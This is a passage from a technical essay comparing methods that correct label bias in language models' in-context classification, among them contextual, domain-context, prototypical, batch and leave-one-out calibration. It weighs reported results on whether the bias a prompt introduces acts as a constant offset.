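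The last step is the same division as in contextual calibration. If the average probability for "hate" were 0.95, the correction would subtract log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, from the log-odds of every tweet, and a tweet would need a probability above 0.95 to count as hateful. The correction depends on the dataset but is the same for every tweet in it. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* observes that some methods apply fixed class priors across all inputs, and this is one such method.

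Fei and colleagues tested it with eight demonstrations, on all 24 datasets with GPT-J and on 12 with GPT-3. They report Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of each class, so a model can't score well by ignoring a class. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-label dataset scores about 33.

| GPT-J, eight demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
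|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 24 datasets | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| News articles (AG News) | 68.4 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |
| Irony in tweets | 60.0 | 50.3 | 62.4 |

Contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score on half of the datasets, while domain-context calibration lowered it on none and produced the largest gains on the datasets with the most domain-label bias. GPT-3's mean score rose from 56.7 to 58.6 with contextual calibration and to 64.3 with domain-context calibration. On three datasets with strong domain-label bias, larger versions of GPT-3 did no better than smaller ones, either without calibration or with contextual calibration. Domain-context calibration improved the scores at every size.

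Without demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered scores on three sets of tweets (hate speech, irony and offensive language). GPT-J's mean score fell from 56.0 to 30.9, roughly what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, and GPT-3's fell from 51.5 to 36.2. Domain-context calibration raised the original scores to 65.9 and 61.4, respectively.

The label names suggest an explanation. In all three tasks the alternative to "hate", "ironic" or "offensive" was "neutral", which is the correct label for "N/A". If GPT-J gave "neutral" a high probability for this filler, contextual calibration would have treated a correct answer as bias and pushed real tweets toward the other label. This is a guess, because Fei and colleagues don't give the filler's scores on these tasks, but it points to a weakness in the idea of a content-free input, since an even split is correct only when the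 absence of content favors no label.

### Are the words evidence?

The 0.95 for "hate" may reflect the filler's content instead of bias, because a scrambled tweet still contains its insults and slurs. A person who saw them might reasonably guess that the source was hateful. The score would then be s*(f) for a filler that has content, and subtracting it would remove real evidence.

Fei and colleagues counter that the random strings have no grammatical meaning and can mix words from all classes. They also describe the two classes of tweets as nearly balanced, although their own list of datasets marks this one as unbalanced. Balance matters because, if the pool is evenly split, evidence for the two labels should largely cancel. Suppose one word is three times as common in hateful tweets and another is three times as common in harmless ones. A random string contains both about equally often,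 so their contributions of log 3 and −log 3 sum to zero. A reader who weighed the words correctly would end up near 50% rather than 95%.

The cancellation need not be exact, and small imbalances add up. Over a string of 20 words, an average surplus of 0.15 per word in favor of "hate" would produce log-odds of 3. The reply is therefore a reason to suspect bias in the 0.95, but not proof that all of it is bias.

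The results on real tweets are stronger support. If the subtraction had removed sound evidence, the verdicts should have become worse, but Macro-F1 on hate speech rose from 32.8 to 61.2. The threshold of 0.5 was therefore badly wrong for this dataset, though this doesn't show that the prompt was responsible. Fei and colleagues suggest that some of the bias may arise because researchers include harmless tweets that look hateful when they build such test sets. The words would then be good evidence of hate in ordinary text but poor evidence in this collection. The size of the bias on each dataset also correlated highly across five models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, as one would expect if the bias came from associations between vocabulary and label names that all the models had learned.

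In another experiment, Fei and colleagues kept the tweets but replaced the labels "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y". Calibrating with random English words then gave nearly the same performance as calibrating with words from the tweets, whereas the difference had been large with the original labels. If the offset were constant, the gap between the two kinds of filler would remain after any change to the prompt, but changing the label names appears to have removed it. Another possible explanation is a change in slope, since meaningless labels may make the model less responsive to every text, which would also shrink the gap. Consistent with this, GPT-J classified the tweets best with "neutral" and "hate" after domain-context calibration had removed the bias.

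Bhatt and Ivanova found evidence of domain dependence without using fillers. They estimated one offset per answer from real questions, then applied these offsets to a different dataset with the same model, prompt format and type of question. The offsets kept at least 80% of their benefit, in both accuracy and balance, in only 200 of 912 pairs. Some of the failures may have other causes, since the offsets have little to correct on a dataset where the model had no strong lean. But if the offsets depended only on the model and prompt format, they should have transferred more often.

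### The length of the filler

"N/A" is also much shorter than most real inputs. Fei and colleagues separated the effects of wording and length by changing one at a time. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall performance. Adding more English words improved it further, and switching to words from the dataset brought another large gain.

"N/A" introduced a bias of its own. On three sets of reviews, calibrating with it left GPT-J's answers biased toward "positive". Longer strings of repeated "N/A" increased this bias, but equally long strings of random English words did not. Because the correction subtracts the filler's score, a surplus of positive answers afterwards means that the score was too low, and so that GPT-J treated "N/A" as slightly negative.

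To test the effect of length, Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest tenth of the texts in each dataset and calibrated both groups with varying numbers of random English words. Longer fillers worked best for the long texts and shorter fillers for the short ones. Unlike the differences between fillers, this result concerns real inputs. It suggests that, under a given prompt, the best offset differs between long and short texts, so a single constant cannot suit both. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from Macro-F1 averaged over many datasets and because the best threshold also shifts if one class is more common among long texts.

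Demonstrations can create a dependence on length as well. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* cites Schoch and Ji (2025), who found that models learn from demonstrations to associate labels with input length. If the negative demonstrations in a prompt are short, a three-character filler resembles them, and its score will be too negative to represent reviews of ordinary length.

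Domain-context calibration matches the dataset's average length, just as it matches its average vocabulary, so it still applies the same correction to a two-word tweet as to a forty-word tweet.

### Asking another model for empty text

A single filler may have quirks, which a large and varied set might average out. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for 1,000 different meaningless inputs, ranging from sentences such as "A message without purpose." to "123abc" and rows of slashes. For most tasks, they then used BERT, an older language model, to rate how naturally the answer template ("It is about …") followed each filler, and kept the best 800. BERT gave the template a probability of 0.9996 of following "This is an example sentence." and 0.0008 of following the slashes. Without demonstrations, this selection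 improved results on four of five tasks, by up to two points, and slightly worsened them on the fifth.

They also distinguish meaningless text from neutral text. When they ran the fillers and a set of neutral film reviews through a sentiment model, the two groups occupied different regions of its internal representation. The distinction matters when the labels are "terrible", "okay" and "great". A neutral review should be labelled "okay", whereas He and colleagues want all three labels to be equally probable for a meaningless string. But if a model represents fillers so differently from real reviews, even neutral ones, there is less reason to expect a prompt to shift the model's predictions for both by the same amount.

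Their correction retrains about 0.1% of the model's parameters until the labels become more equally probable for the meaningless inputs. Because it changes the network rather than subtracting from the output, it can affect each input differently, so it is not a constant offset. On eight datasets without demonstrations, RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, averaged 44.3 with no correction, 51.1 when they divided its output probabilities by those for a hand-written filler, and 54.0 with retraining. With demonstrations, the figures were 55.5, 60.2 and 64.6. Llama 2 7B, for which they had to update the whole model, rose from 44.0 to 50.6 without demonstrations.

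Retraining's advantage over dividing the outputs doesn't show that the bias varied between inputs, because the two methods also used different fillers, and He and colleagues attribute the division's unstable results to its sensitivity to the hand-written string. On tweets, the division's score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, against 0.4 for retraining. In the one task with two labels, the division did slightly better (64.0 against 62.7).

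Retraining also had to stop early. Accuracy rose after one or a few batches of 32 fillers but fell and became erratic with more training, since the easiest way to make the labels equally probable for meaningless text is to make them equally probable for all text. Equal probabilities on fillers are therefore not a sufficient goal for a correction.

### Fillers on newer models

Recent tests have given mixed results. Bhatt and Ivanova applied contextual calibration, with the original three fillers, to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. Accuracy rose by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-no questions. It also rose by 11.7 and 8.7 points on two entailment sets, although "N/A" was known to work poorly with paired sentences. However, the bias itself hardly changed on the entailment sets.

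On four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the correction lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points. The clearest case is the social-science questions, where the distance between the model's answers and an even split over the four letters rose from 0.04 to 0.39. The model must have strongly preferred some letters when given the fillers but not when given real questions, so the correction introduced a bias where there had been almost none. The assumption that real inputs receive the same push as an empty one clearly fails here. The version of the model trained to follow instructions lost at most 1.7 points.

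Tests on later open models are no more encouraging. Guo and Yuan tested models including Qwen3.5-9B, from 2026, and found that contextual calibration fixed the problem in 16 of the 45 conditions where a model gave nearly every input the same label.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested contextual calibration on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model. They asked the model to rate texts on numbered scales, for example from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". They then reversed the numbering in both the instructions and the demonstrations, converted the new ratings back to the original scale, and counted how many had changed. Across five datasets, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed ratings by 3.3 points.

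That second figure bears on whether the offset is constant. If each numbering only added its own offset to each rating, subtracting the score of a fixed filler would remove the offsets completely, and changing the numbering should not change any rating. This holds even if the filler is far from neutral or all ratings share a common slope. Averaging several fillers' probabilities makes the cancellation inexact, which could change some borderline ratings, but it would hardly make the model less consistent than it was without correction. So the reversed numbering either affected different texts differently or affected "N/A" in a way that it did not affect real texts. Deciding between these explanations requires estimating the offset from real inputs.

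## Comparing corrections estimated from real inputs

Estimating the offset from real inputs avoids the question of whether a filler is neutral, because the prompt affects these inputs in the same way as the inputs to be classified. The unbiased score of any single review is unknown, but a set of reviews can be used to estimate the neutral score, which should lie between the scores of the positive reviews and those of the negative ones. One can do this without labels, either by looking for two clusters of scores and putting the threshold between them or by using the average score as the threshold.

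### Fitting a cluster for each class

In *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2022) found that moving the classification threshold away from the usual probability of 0.5 could change the accuracy of GPT-2-Large and GPT-J from near the best published results to random guessing. Every prompt had a range of thresholds that worked well, but the location of that range varied with the prompt and model.

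Their method, *prototypical calibration*, finds the boundary between the classes from unlabelled texts:

1. Run the prompt on a set of texts from the task and record the log probability of every label for each text.
2. Fit one Gaussian (bell-shaped) cluster per class to these scores.
3. Match the clusters to the labels.
4. Repeat the fit from 100 random starting points and keep the one with the best match.
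5. Give each new text the label of the cluster under which its scores are most probable.

The second step treats the scores as a mixture:

P(v) = Σ_n α_n G(v; μ_n, V_n)

Here v is the list of log probabilities for one text, and G is the Gaussian density. Each cluster n has a center μ_n, a covariance matrix V_n that describes its spread, and a share α_n of the texts. Expectation-maximization fits the clusters. It starts from provisional clusters and calculates the probability that each text belongs to each cluster. It then recalculates every cluster's center, spread and share, weighting each text by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

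The clusters are unlabeled, so Han and colleagues compare every possible way of pairing them with labels. For each pairing, they add up the average log probability of the proposed label in each cluster, and they choose the pairing with the highest total. With two labels, the cluster with the higher average log-odds of "positive" gets that label. A prompt that strongly favors "positive" may raise both averages above zero, but this doesn't affect the pairing.

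Unlike the corrections based on fillers, this method can draw a curved boundary. With two labels, the log-odds s determine both log probabilities, so the effect is easiest to see if one fits the clusters to s directly. The boundary lies where the two densities are equal:

(s − μ₊)² / (2σ₊²) + log σ₊ = (s − μ₋)² / (2σ₋²) + log σ₋

If the clusters have the same standard deviation σ, the s² terms cancel and the only solution is the midpoint between the two centers. Prototypical calibration then subtracts a constant offset, like the other methods. If the standard deviations differ, the equation is quadratic and has two solutions. Suppose the positive cluster is centered at 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the negative cluster is centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 2. The densities are equal at about 0.6 and 5.4, so the method labels a review positive only if its log-odds are between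 these values. A review with log-odds of 6, to which the model assigns a 0.998 probability of being positive, is labeled negative because the wider negative cluster is more likely to produce extreme scores in either direction. With more labels, the squared terms make the boundary between two classes curved.

The curve in prototypical calibration depends only on the scores, so two reviews with the same scores get the same label even if their wording differs. The method therefore can't correct a bias that affects the two reviews differently.

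Han and colleagues tested five models, from 0.8 to 176 billion parameters, on nine datasets with zero to eight demonstrations. Accuracy with prototypical calibration averaged 13 percentage points higher than without correction and 6 points higher than with contextual calibration. For GPT-2-XL on film reviews with four demonstrations, accuracy was 66.3% without correction, 79.9% with contextual calibration and 90.4% with prototypical calibration. The standard deviations across prompts were 13.7, 10.2 and 0.6 points, in that order. The prompts had therefore mostly shifted the best threshold, as an offset would, and left the reviews in a usable order. The gains were smaller for the largest model, Bloom, whose average accuracy with eight demonstrations rose from 75.8% to 80.2%.

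The method did not help GPT-2-XL on an entailment task, where the model's scores hardly separated the classes. The clusters that fit the scores best also do not always correspond to the classes. For GPT-J on encyclopedia entries with one demonstration, keeping the fit with the highest likelihood gave 77.7% accuracy, while keeping the fit that best matched the labels gave 90.0%.

### Averaging the scores

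*Batch calibration*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed a year later, does without clusters. It averages each label's log probability over a batch of M unlabelled inputs and subtracts the average:

b̂_j = (1/M) Σ_i log p(y_j | x_i, C)

verdict = the label j with the highest value of log p(y_j | x, C) − b̂_j

With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds of the batch, s̄(C), from each input's log-odds. It requires no extra runs of the model, whereas domain-context calibration requires 20 per prompt. The average can come from the whole test set or from a running estimate that improves as inputs arrive.

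If the prompt adds a constant offset, the batch average contains the same offset, and it cancels:

s(x, C) − s̄(C) = s*(x) − (average of s* over the batch)

The correction then needs no assumptions about fillers, and it removes a domain-dependent offset if the whole batch comes from one domain. But it assumes that the unbiased scores in the batch average zero. If they don't, every corrected score is off by the same amount.

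Zhou and colleagues also describe the correction as dividing each probability by its average, which is not quite the same as subtracting the average log-odds. For two reviews with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the average probability is 0.745, or 1.1 in log-odds, while the average of the log-odds is 2.3. Both versions subtract a constant from the log-odds, but confident predictions affect that constant more when the log-odds are averaged, as Zhou and colleagues did in their experiments.

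### The comparison on PaLM 2

Zhou and colleagues compared the four corrections on 13 tasks, using the small and large versions of Google's 2023 model family PaLM 2. Each prompt contained one demonstration per class, and they averaged the results over five sets of demonstrations. Most tasks involve more than one text, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) or answering a yes-no question about a passage (BoolQ).

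| Accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| PaLM 2-S, film reviews | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| PaLM 2-S, QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| PaLM 2-L, QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 87.9 |
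| PaLM 2-L, BoolQ | 90.0 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 64.4 | 90.1 |

Batch calibration, which performed best, subtracts a constant offset, while prototypical calibration, which uses a more flexible boundary, was unstable. Contextual and domain-context calibration also subtract constants, but they estimate them differently. With PaLM 2-S, the best and worst constants differ by 12 points on average, compared with 7 points between batch and prototypical calibration, so the method of estimating the constant matters a great deal.

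All the corrections helped on film reviews, but contextual calibration cut PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when "N/A" stands for both the question and the answer, the model treats the second "N/A" as entailed by the identical first one. The high score for "entailment" would then be a reasonable answer for the filler, and subtracting it would be a mistake. But subtracting a high "entailment" score should push real pairs toward "not entailment", whereas they describe the corrected predictions as biased toward "entailment". The reason the filler worked so poorly on this task therefore remains uncertain.

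Prototypical calibration's accuracy can vary widely between sets of demonstrations, which its average doesn't show. For PaLM 2-L on BoolQ, the standard deviation across the five sets was 22 points, compared with 0.6 without correction. Zhou and colleagues found that the method needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs for stable results, while batch calibration did well with about 10. However, small samples don't explain its worst failures, because on BoolQ it was fitted to 3,270 questions. On an entailment set with only 56 items, it did better than any other method with PaLM 2-S (81.1%).

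A likelier cause is that the mixture has many more parameters to estimate without labeled examples. For two labels, it has 11 free parameters and batch calibration has one. For 14 labels, it has 1,679 and batch calibration has 13. When the classes overlap, many different pairs of clusters fit the scores about equally well, and some of them correspond poorly to the classes. Han and colleagues tested mainly on sentiment and topics, where the classes are easier to separate, which may be why their results were better.

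The comparison therefore shows that a constant is easier to estimate than a curve, but it does not show that the bias is constant. If the scores contain too little information to fit a correction with the right form, a simpler correction can perform better.

Zhou and colleagues also tried subtracting γ times the average, choosing γ between −5 and 5 by accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. When a task has two labels, changing γ only moves the threshold, so this method is close to using labelled examples to find the best constant. Mean accuracy on the 13 tasks rose from 74.3% to 75.3% with one set of demonstrations. On the eight tasks with two labels, the mean gain was 1.1 points, so the plain average was usually a good estimate of the best constant. The main exception was MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.3%.

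Their results with different label names are more informative about the form of the bias. If the label names changed only the offset and a positive slope, every pair would give the same verdicts after correction. Zhou and colleagues tried ten pairs of label names, including emoji, on RTE, a two-label entailment task with 277 items. PaLM 2-S's accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 81.2% before correction. After correction, nine pairs gave between 78.0% and 84.1%, and the tenth gave 70.0%. The 14-point gap between the highest and lowest means that at least 39 items received different verdicts. An offset could therefore account for much of the original variation, but even an offset and a positive slope together can't account for the rest.

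### When one class is more common

Batch calibration treats the average score as neutral, which is reasonable if half of the inputs are positive. Suppose instead that 80% of them are positive, positive reviews score +2, negative ones score −2, and the prompt adds no bias. The average is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and batch calibration subtracts 1.2 from every score. The table also includes a weaker positive review that was not part of the batch.

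| Review | Unbiased log-odds (probability of "positive") | After subtracting 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical positive | 2.0 (0.88) | 0.8 (0.69) |
| Weaker positive | 1.0 (0.73) | −0.2 (0.45) |
| Typical negative | −2.0 (0.12) | −3.2 (0.04) |

The typical reviews keep their verdicts, though with different confidence, and the weaker positive review becomes negative. If the prompt had added an offset, the correction would have removed it and still subtracted 1.2 too much. This extra subtraction also moves the scores in the wrong direction, because for a classifier that expects equal shares, the correction of Saerens and colleagues would add log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, to every score.

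An average score of 1.2 could therefore come from a biased prompt or from a batch with many positive reviews. Using equal numbers of positive and negative reviews doesn't fully solve this problem. If positive reviews scored +4 and negative ones −1 without any influence from the prompt, the average would still be 1.5.

Unequal classes may explain some of batch calibration's losses, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the class shares. Without demonstrations, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on two sets of paraphrases (from 69.1% to 65.0% and from 60.2% to 56.2%), on BoolQ (from 86.5% to 84.0%) and on the 56-item entailment set (from 85.7% to 67.9%). These figures come from a single run. Averaged over the 13 tasks, batch calibration still raised accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%, while prototypical calibration lowered it to 52.2%.

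Prototypical calibration is partly protected against unequal classes. In the example, the two cluster centers stay at +2 and −2 whatever the class shares are, so their midpoint stays at 0. Han and colleagues therefore leave the shares α out when they assign a new text to a cluster. They tested this with GPT-2-XL on film reviews and on sentences that are either subjective or objective, varying the share of positive examples in the unlabelled set. Balanced sets gave the best accuracy, but even the most unbalanced ones gave better results than contextual calibration.

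With labelled examples, one can remove the effect of the class shares directly by averaging the scores within each class and then averaging the class means. Bhatt and Ivanova get the same result by drawing equal numbers of questions for each correct answer. Their method, RBCorr, subtracts each answer's mean log probability over these questions, so it is another constant offset. They found that 100 labelled questions were enough for stable results. The table shows how three corrections changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the datasets of each type.

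| Change in accuracy (points) | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions (4 datasets) | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Entailment, three answers (2 datasets) | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Exam questions, four answers (4 datasets) | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Because these test sets are balanced, batch calibration and RBCorr estimate nearly the same constants, and their gains are similar. The small difference may arise because Bhatt and Ivanova used the running version of batch calibration, whose early estimates rest on few questions. Using labels, as RBCorr does, made more difference to the remaining bias. On the yes-no questions about short passages, the distance from an even split fell from 0.41 to 0.10 with batch calibration and to 0.01 with RBCorr.

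The constants rarely worked outside the conditions in which Bhatt and Ivanova estimated them. When they applied constants from one prompt format to another, with the same model and dataset, only 65 of 624 cases kept at least 80% of the benefit. An offset that depends on the prompt context would explain this result.

Removing prompt-induced bias and adjusting to the true class shares are separate tasks, and one can interfere with the other. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* tested a correction based on content-free inputs as a substitute for adjusting to the class shares. On datasets of financial sentences and hate speech, the correction lowered Macro-F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points for every system that used no demonstrations. Estimating the new shares from unlabelled data helped a little. For the system Jev on the hate-speech data, this estimate reduced the average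 calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254, while a procedure that also used labelled data reduced it to 0.071.

### How much bias remains

Reif and Schwartz measured bias before and after correction on 279 tasks, using models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. Their outcome measure was the relative spread of accuracy across the classes. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-label task scores 1. With two or fewer demonstrations, the Llama 2 models averaged at least 0.6, and the versions without instruction tuning were close to 0.9. Eight demonstrations lowered the score to about 0.4, and adding more hardly changed it.

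Contextual calibration gave little or no improvement and increased the bias of the instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no demonstrations but mostly failed for instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and strings of random words differ too much from the texts used to instruction-tune these models.

They therefore estimated the offset from the demonstrations, which are real inputs with known labels. A model could simply copy a demonstration's label from the prompt, so they remove each demonstration in turn and ask the model to classify it using the others. To allow for unequal numbers of demonstrations per class, they average within each class first:

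p̂(y) = (1/|Y|) Σ_ℓ [ average of p(y | x_i, C₋ᵢ) over demonstrations i with label ℓ ]

Here Y is the set of labels and C₋ᵢ is the prompt without demonstration i. *Leave-one-out calibration* uses the result in place of the filler's probabilities in contextual calibration, so it also applies a constant offset. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, it gave better performance and less bias than contextual or domain-context calibration. It performed nearly as well as retraining a small part of the model on 16 further labelled examples, with less bias on both of Reif and Schwartz's measures.

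One weakness of the method is that it estimates the offset from prompts with one demonstration missing but applies it to the full prompt. Removing a positive example lowers the share of positive labels in the prompt, and removing the last example can change which label the model saw most recently. These effects are probably small with 16 demonstrations but could matter with four, where the method often performed only about as well as the next best one.

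Considerable bias remained on some tasks even after leave-one-out calibration, but with two labels this isn't evidence against a constant offset. Raising the threshold for "positive" lowers accuracy on positive inputs and raises it on negative ones, so the two are about equal at some threshold, unless many inputs have exactly the same score. Some constant would therefore bring Reif and Schwartz's outcome measure close to zero, whatever form the bias takes. Since 197 of their tasks have two labels, much of the remaining bias must come from poor estimates of the constant. A model that can't tell the classes apart could also reach zero, with 50% accuracy on each.

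### Recent tests of whether a constant is enough

Labels of several tokens cause a failure that a better estimate of the constant may not fix. A model's probability for such a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to have lower probabilities. Contextual calibration divides by the label's probability for a filler input, which would cancel this penalty if it were the same for every input. But *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* found that the correction favored long labels regardless of the text, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's average Macro-F1 from 54.2 to 15.4 across eight datasets with five demonstrations.

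The paper's own method takes the nth root of the probability of a label with n tokens before dividing by the filler's value, and it reached 63.5. This root divides the log probability by n, so the method multiplies each label's score by a slope of 1/n before subtracting an offset. The length penalty must have been larger with the filler than with real texts, and rescaling largely corrected the difference. The paper has no comparison with the best-fitting constants, so the result doesn't show how much a better offset alone could have recovered. On two datasets with few, simple labels, the method did worse than no correction.

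In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) used contextual and batch calibration to test whether a constant bias toward one answer explains skewed predictions. They asked Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B to decide whether short extracts from computer logs showed an anomaly. Each of their four datasets had 150 extracts, half of them anomalous. The prompt contained no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar labelled extracts retrieved by search. This gave 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt type. Patel and colleagues called a combination skewed if the model answered "anomaly" for more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the extracts.

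| Skewed combinations, by log probability | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples (8) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed examples (8) | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar examples (8) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (24) | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither correction had the same effect as retrieval, which gives the model similar examples chosen for each extract. Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label does not reproduce that effect.

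That is a fair description of the two corrections they tested, but the result doesn't rule out a constant offset. With two answers, a threshold at the median score always produces an even split, apart from ties. Batch calibration uses the mean, which a few extreme scores can pull far from the median. For example, if 90 extracts score 3 and 10 score −6, the mean is 2.1, and subtracting it still leaves 90% of the extracts above zero. The mean was therefore a poor choice of constant in at least half of the combinations.

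Patel and colleagues report how many combinations were skewed after each correction but not how accurate the verdicts were, and evenly split verdicts can still be wrong. Retrieval also gives the models information, which could have reduced the skew by helping them separate anomalous from normal extracts, even without any input-dependent bias. In their main experiment, retrieval raised F1 from 0.51–0.73 to 0.88–0.94 on logs from a supercomputer and a large computing cluster.

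Their additional runs with two other models suggest that the lean depends on the domain. With no examples in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "anomaly" for 92% of the supercomputer extracts and 86% of the cluster extracts, but only 11% of those from a distributed file system and 18% from a cloud platform. Llama 3.1 70B leaned in the same direction as Claude on each dataset. The task instructions and the true share of anomalies were the same throughout, so a single offset for the prompt would not by itself produce opposite leans.

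Missing evidence in the extracts may also explain the results for the file-system logs. Each label applies to a whole block of data, whose log entries may be scattered, but each extract contains only five consecutive lines. If those lines don't reveal the anomaly, "normal" is a reasonable answer and not a sign of bias. Every correction based on average scores has the same ambiguity, because the average combines the influence of the prompt with whatever the inputs justify. When the same inputs are scored under two prompts, the difference between the averages can be attributed to the prompts.

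## Experiments that hold the inputs fixed and change the prompt

Guo and Yuan kept the texts the same and changed the label words and the order and number of demonstrations in the prompt. They were studying *label collapse*, their term for a model giving nearly every input the same label. Several of their results are relevant to whether the bias is a constant offset, although they did not set out to test this.

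### Label words and the order of demonstrations

The study covers five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B generate one token at a time. LLaDA-8B-Base, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several rounds. Each model classified 200 texts for every combination of label words, order and number of demonstrations. The texts were sentences from film reviews or requests that might be unsafe.

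The experiments used 20 pairs of label words. Some suited the task, such as "positive" and "negative". Others were arbitrary, such as "circle" and "square", so the model could learn which word stood for which class only from the demonstrations. The demonstrations were arranged in four orders: alternating labels, all of one label and then all of the other, blocks of three, and shuffled. With an even number of demonstrations, every order contained both labels equally often, which rules out majority-label bias.

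A condition counted as collapsed if one word made up at least 80% of the answers and accuracy was about 60% or lower. "Circle" made up at least 80% of the answers in 170 of the 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations. All five models could do the task with "strong" and "weak". For most pairs, the outcome depended on the model and often on the order. The table shows how often a model with eight demonstrations chose the first word of the pair.

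| Model and label words | Alternating | Grouped | Blocks of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct, cat/dog | 82% | 17% | 47% |
| iLLaDA, clean/toxic | 43% | 1% | 20% |
| LLaDA-8B-Base, safe/unsafe | 35% | 2% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, safe/unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding a single demonstration could also shift the model's scores. When the labels alternated, Llama-3's average log-odds of "true" against "false" were between 3 and 4 for even numbers of demonstrations and near zero for odd numbers. Odd-numbered sets had one extra "true" example, placed last, so both majority-label bias and recency bias should have raised the log-odds. They fell instead, and Guo and Yuan have no explanation for this.

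These results show that the bias from a prompt can be large, but a share of answers or an average score cannot show whether it was equal for all texts. The effects of the corrections are more informative on this question.

### What subtracting the average repaired

Guo and Yuan applied several corrections to 86 conditions with eight demonstrations, 45 of which had collapsed. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of the collapsed conditions. Subtracting the score each text gets without demonstrations, a form of pointwise mutual information scoring, repaired 4. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score of the 200 texts, rebalanced the answers in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

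They regard the 45 out of 45 result as their strongest causal evidence that each condition has one shared offset. But setting the threshold at the average rebalances almost any set of scores, and they counted any answer share between 20% and 80% as balanced. Even in an exponential distribution, which is very lopsided, 63% of scores fall on one side of the average and 37% on the other.

The 36 conditions with restored accuracy are stronger evidence, because the arithmetic of centring doesn't guarantee accuracy. Accuracy reached at least 89% in 25 of them. Results were similar for three more pairs of label words chosen after the main analysis, where centring rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions and raised accuracy to at least 70% in 207 of them. The models therefore still ranked the texts usefully in most collapsed conditions, but they could do so even if the prompt shifted some texts more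 than others.

Guo and Yuan conclude that the scores in the other nine conditions carried no information about the text. They base this on poor accuracy at a single threshold, the average. That is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a measure of how well the scores rank the texts. In eight of the nine conditions, no other reference point helped either. In the ninth, Llama-3 with "ancient" and "modern", contextual calibration corrected the poor accuracy, though results for this pair also varied between versions of the experiment.

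If the ranking was lost, these conditions are evidence against a constant offset, because an offset preserves the ranking. Llama-3 could classify the same reviews with the same demonstrations when the labels were "strong" and "weak", so in that case changing the label words must have done something other than add an offset, such as reducing the slope almost to zero.

The correction that uses each text's own score provides a sharper test. Write C₈ for a prompt with eight demonstrations and C₀ for the prompt without any. Under a constant offset, the corrected score is

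s(x, C₈) − s(x, C₀) = b(C₈) − b(C₀)

The right-hand side is the same for every text, so every text should get the same label. The correction should therefore have ruined all 41 conditions that had not collapsed, but it ruined only five. In the other 36, the demonstrations must have raised some texts' scores and lowered others'.

That is hardly surprising, since demonstrations teach the model which word stands for which class. The result means that an offset can't describe the demonstrations' whole effect, but much of that effect is learning the task, which nobody would want to remove. Whether reordering the same demonstrations adds a constant is a separate question. Guo and Yuan computed the log-odds of each text under the different orders, so they could answer it by subtracting the scores text by text, but they report only answer shares and averages.

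### Where the filler's score falls short

To explain why contextual calibration repaired some conditions and not others, Guo and Yuan define a *prior share*:

prior share = |log-odds of the fillers| / |average log-odds of the real texts|

They calculated this share for the 38 most severely collapsed conditions, where one word made up at least 95% of the answers. Contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 conditions with a share below 0.55, but four of the five with a share of 0.8 or more. Results between these values were mixed.

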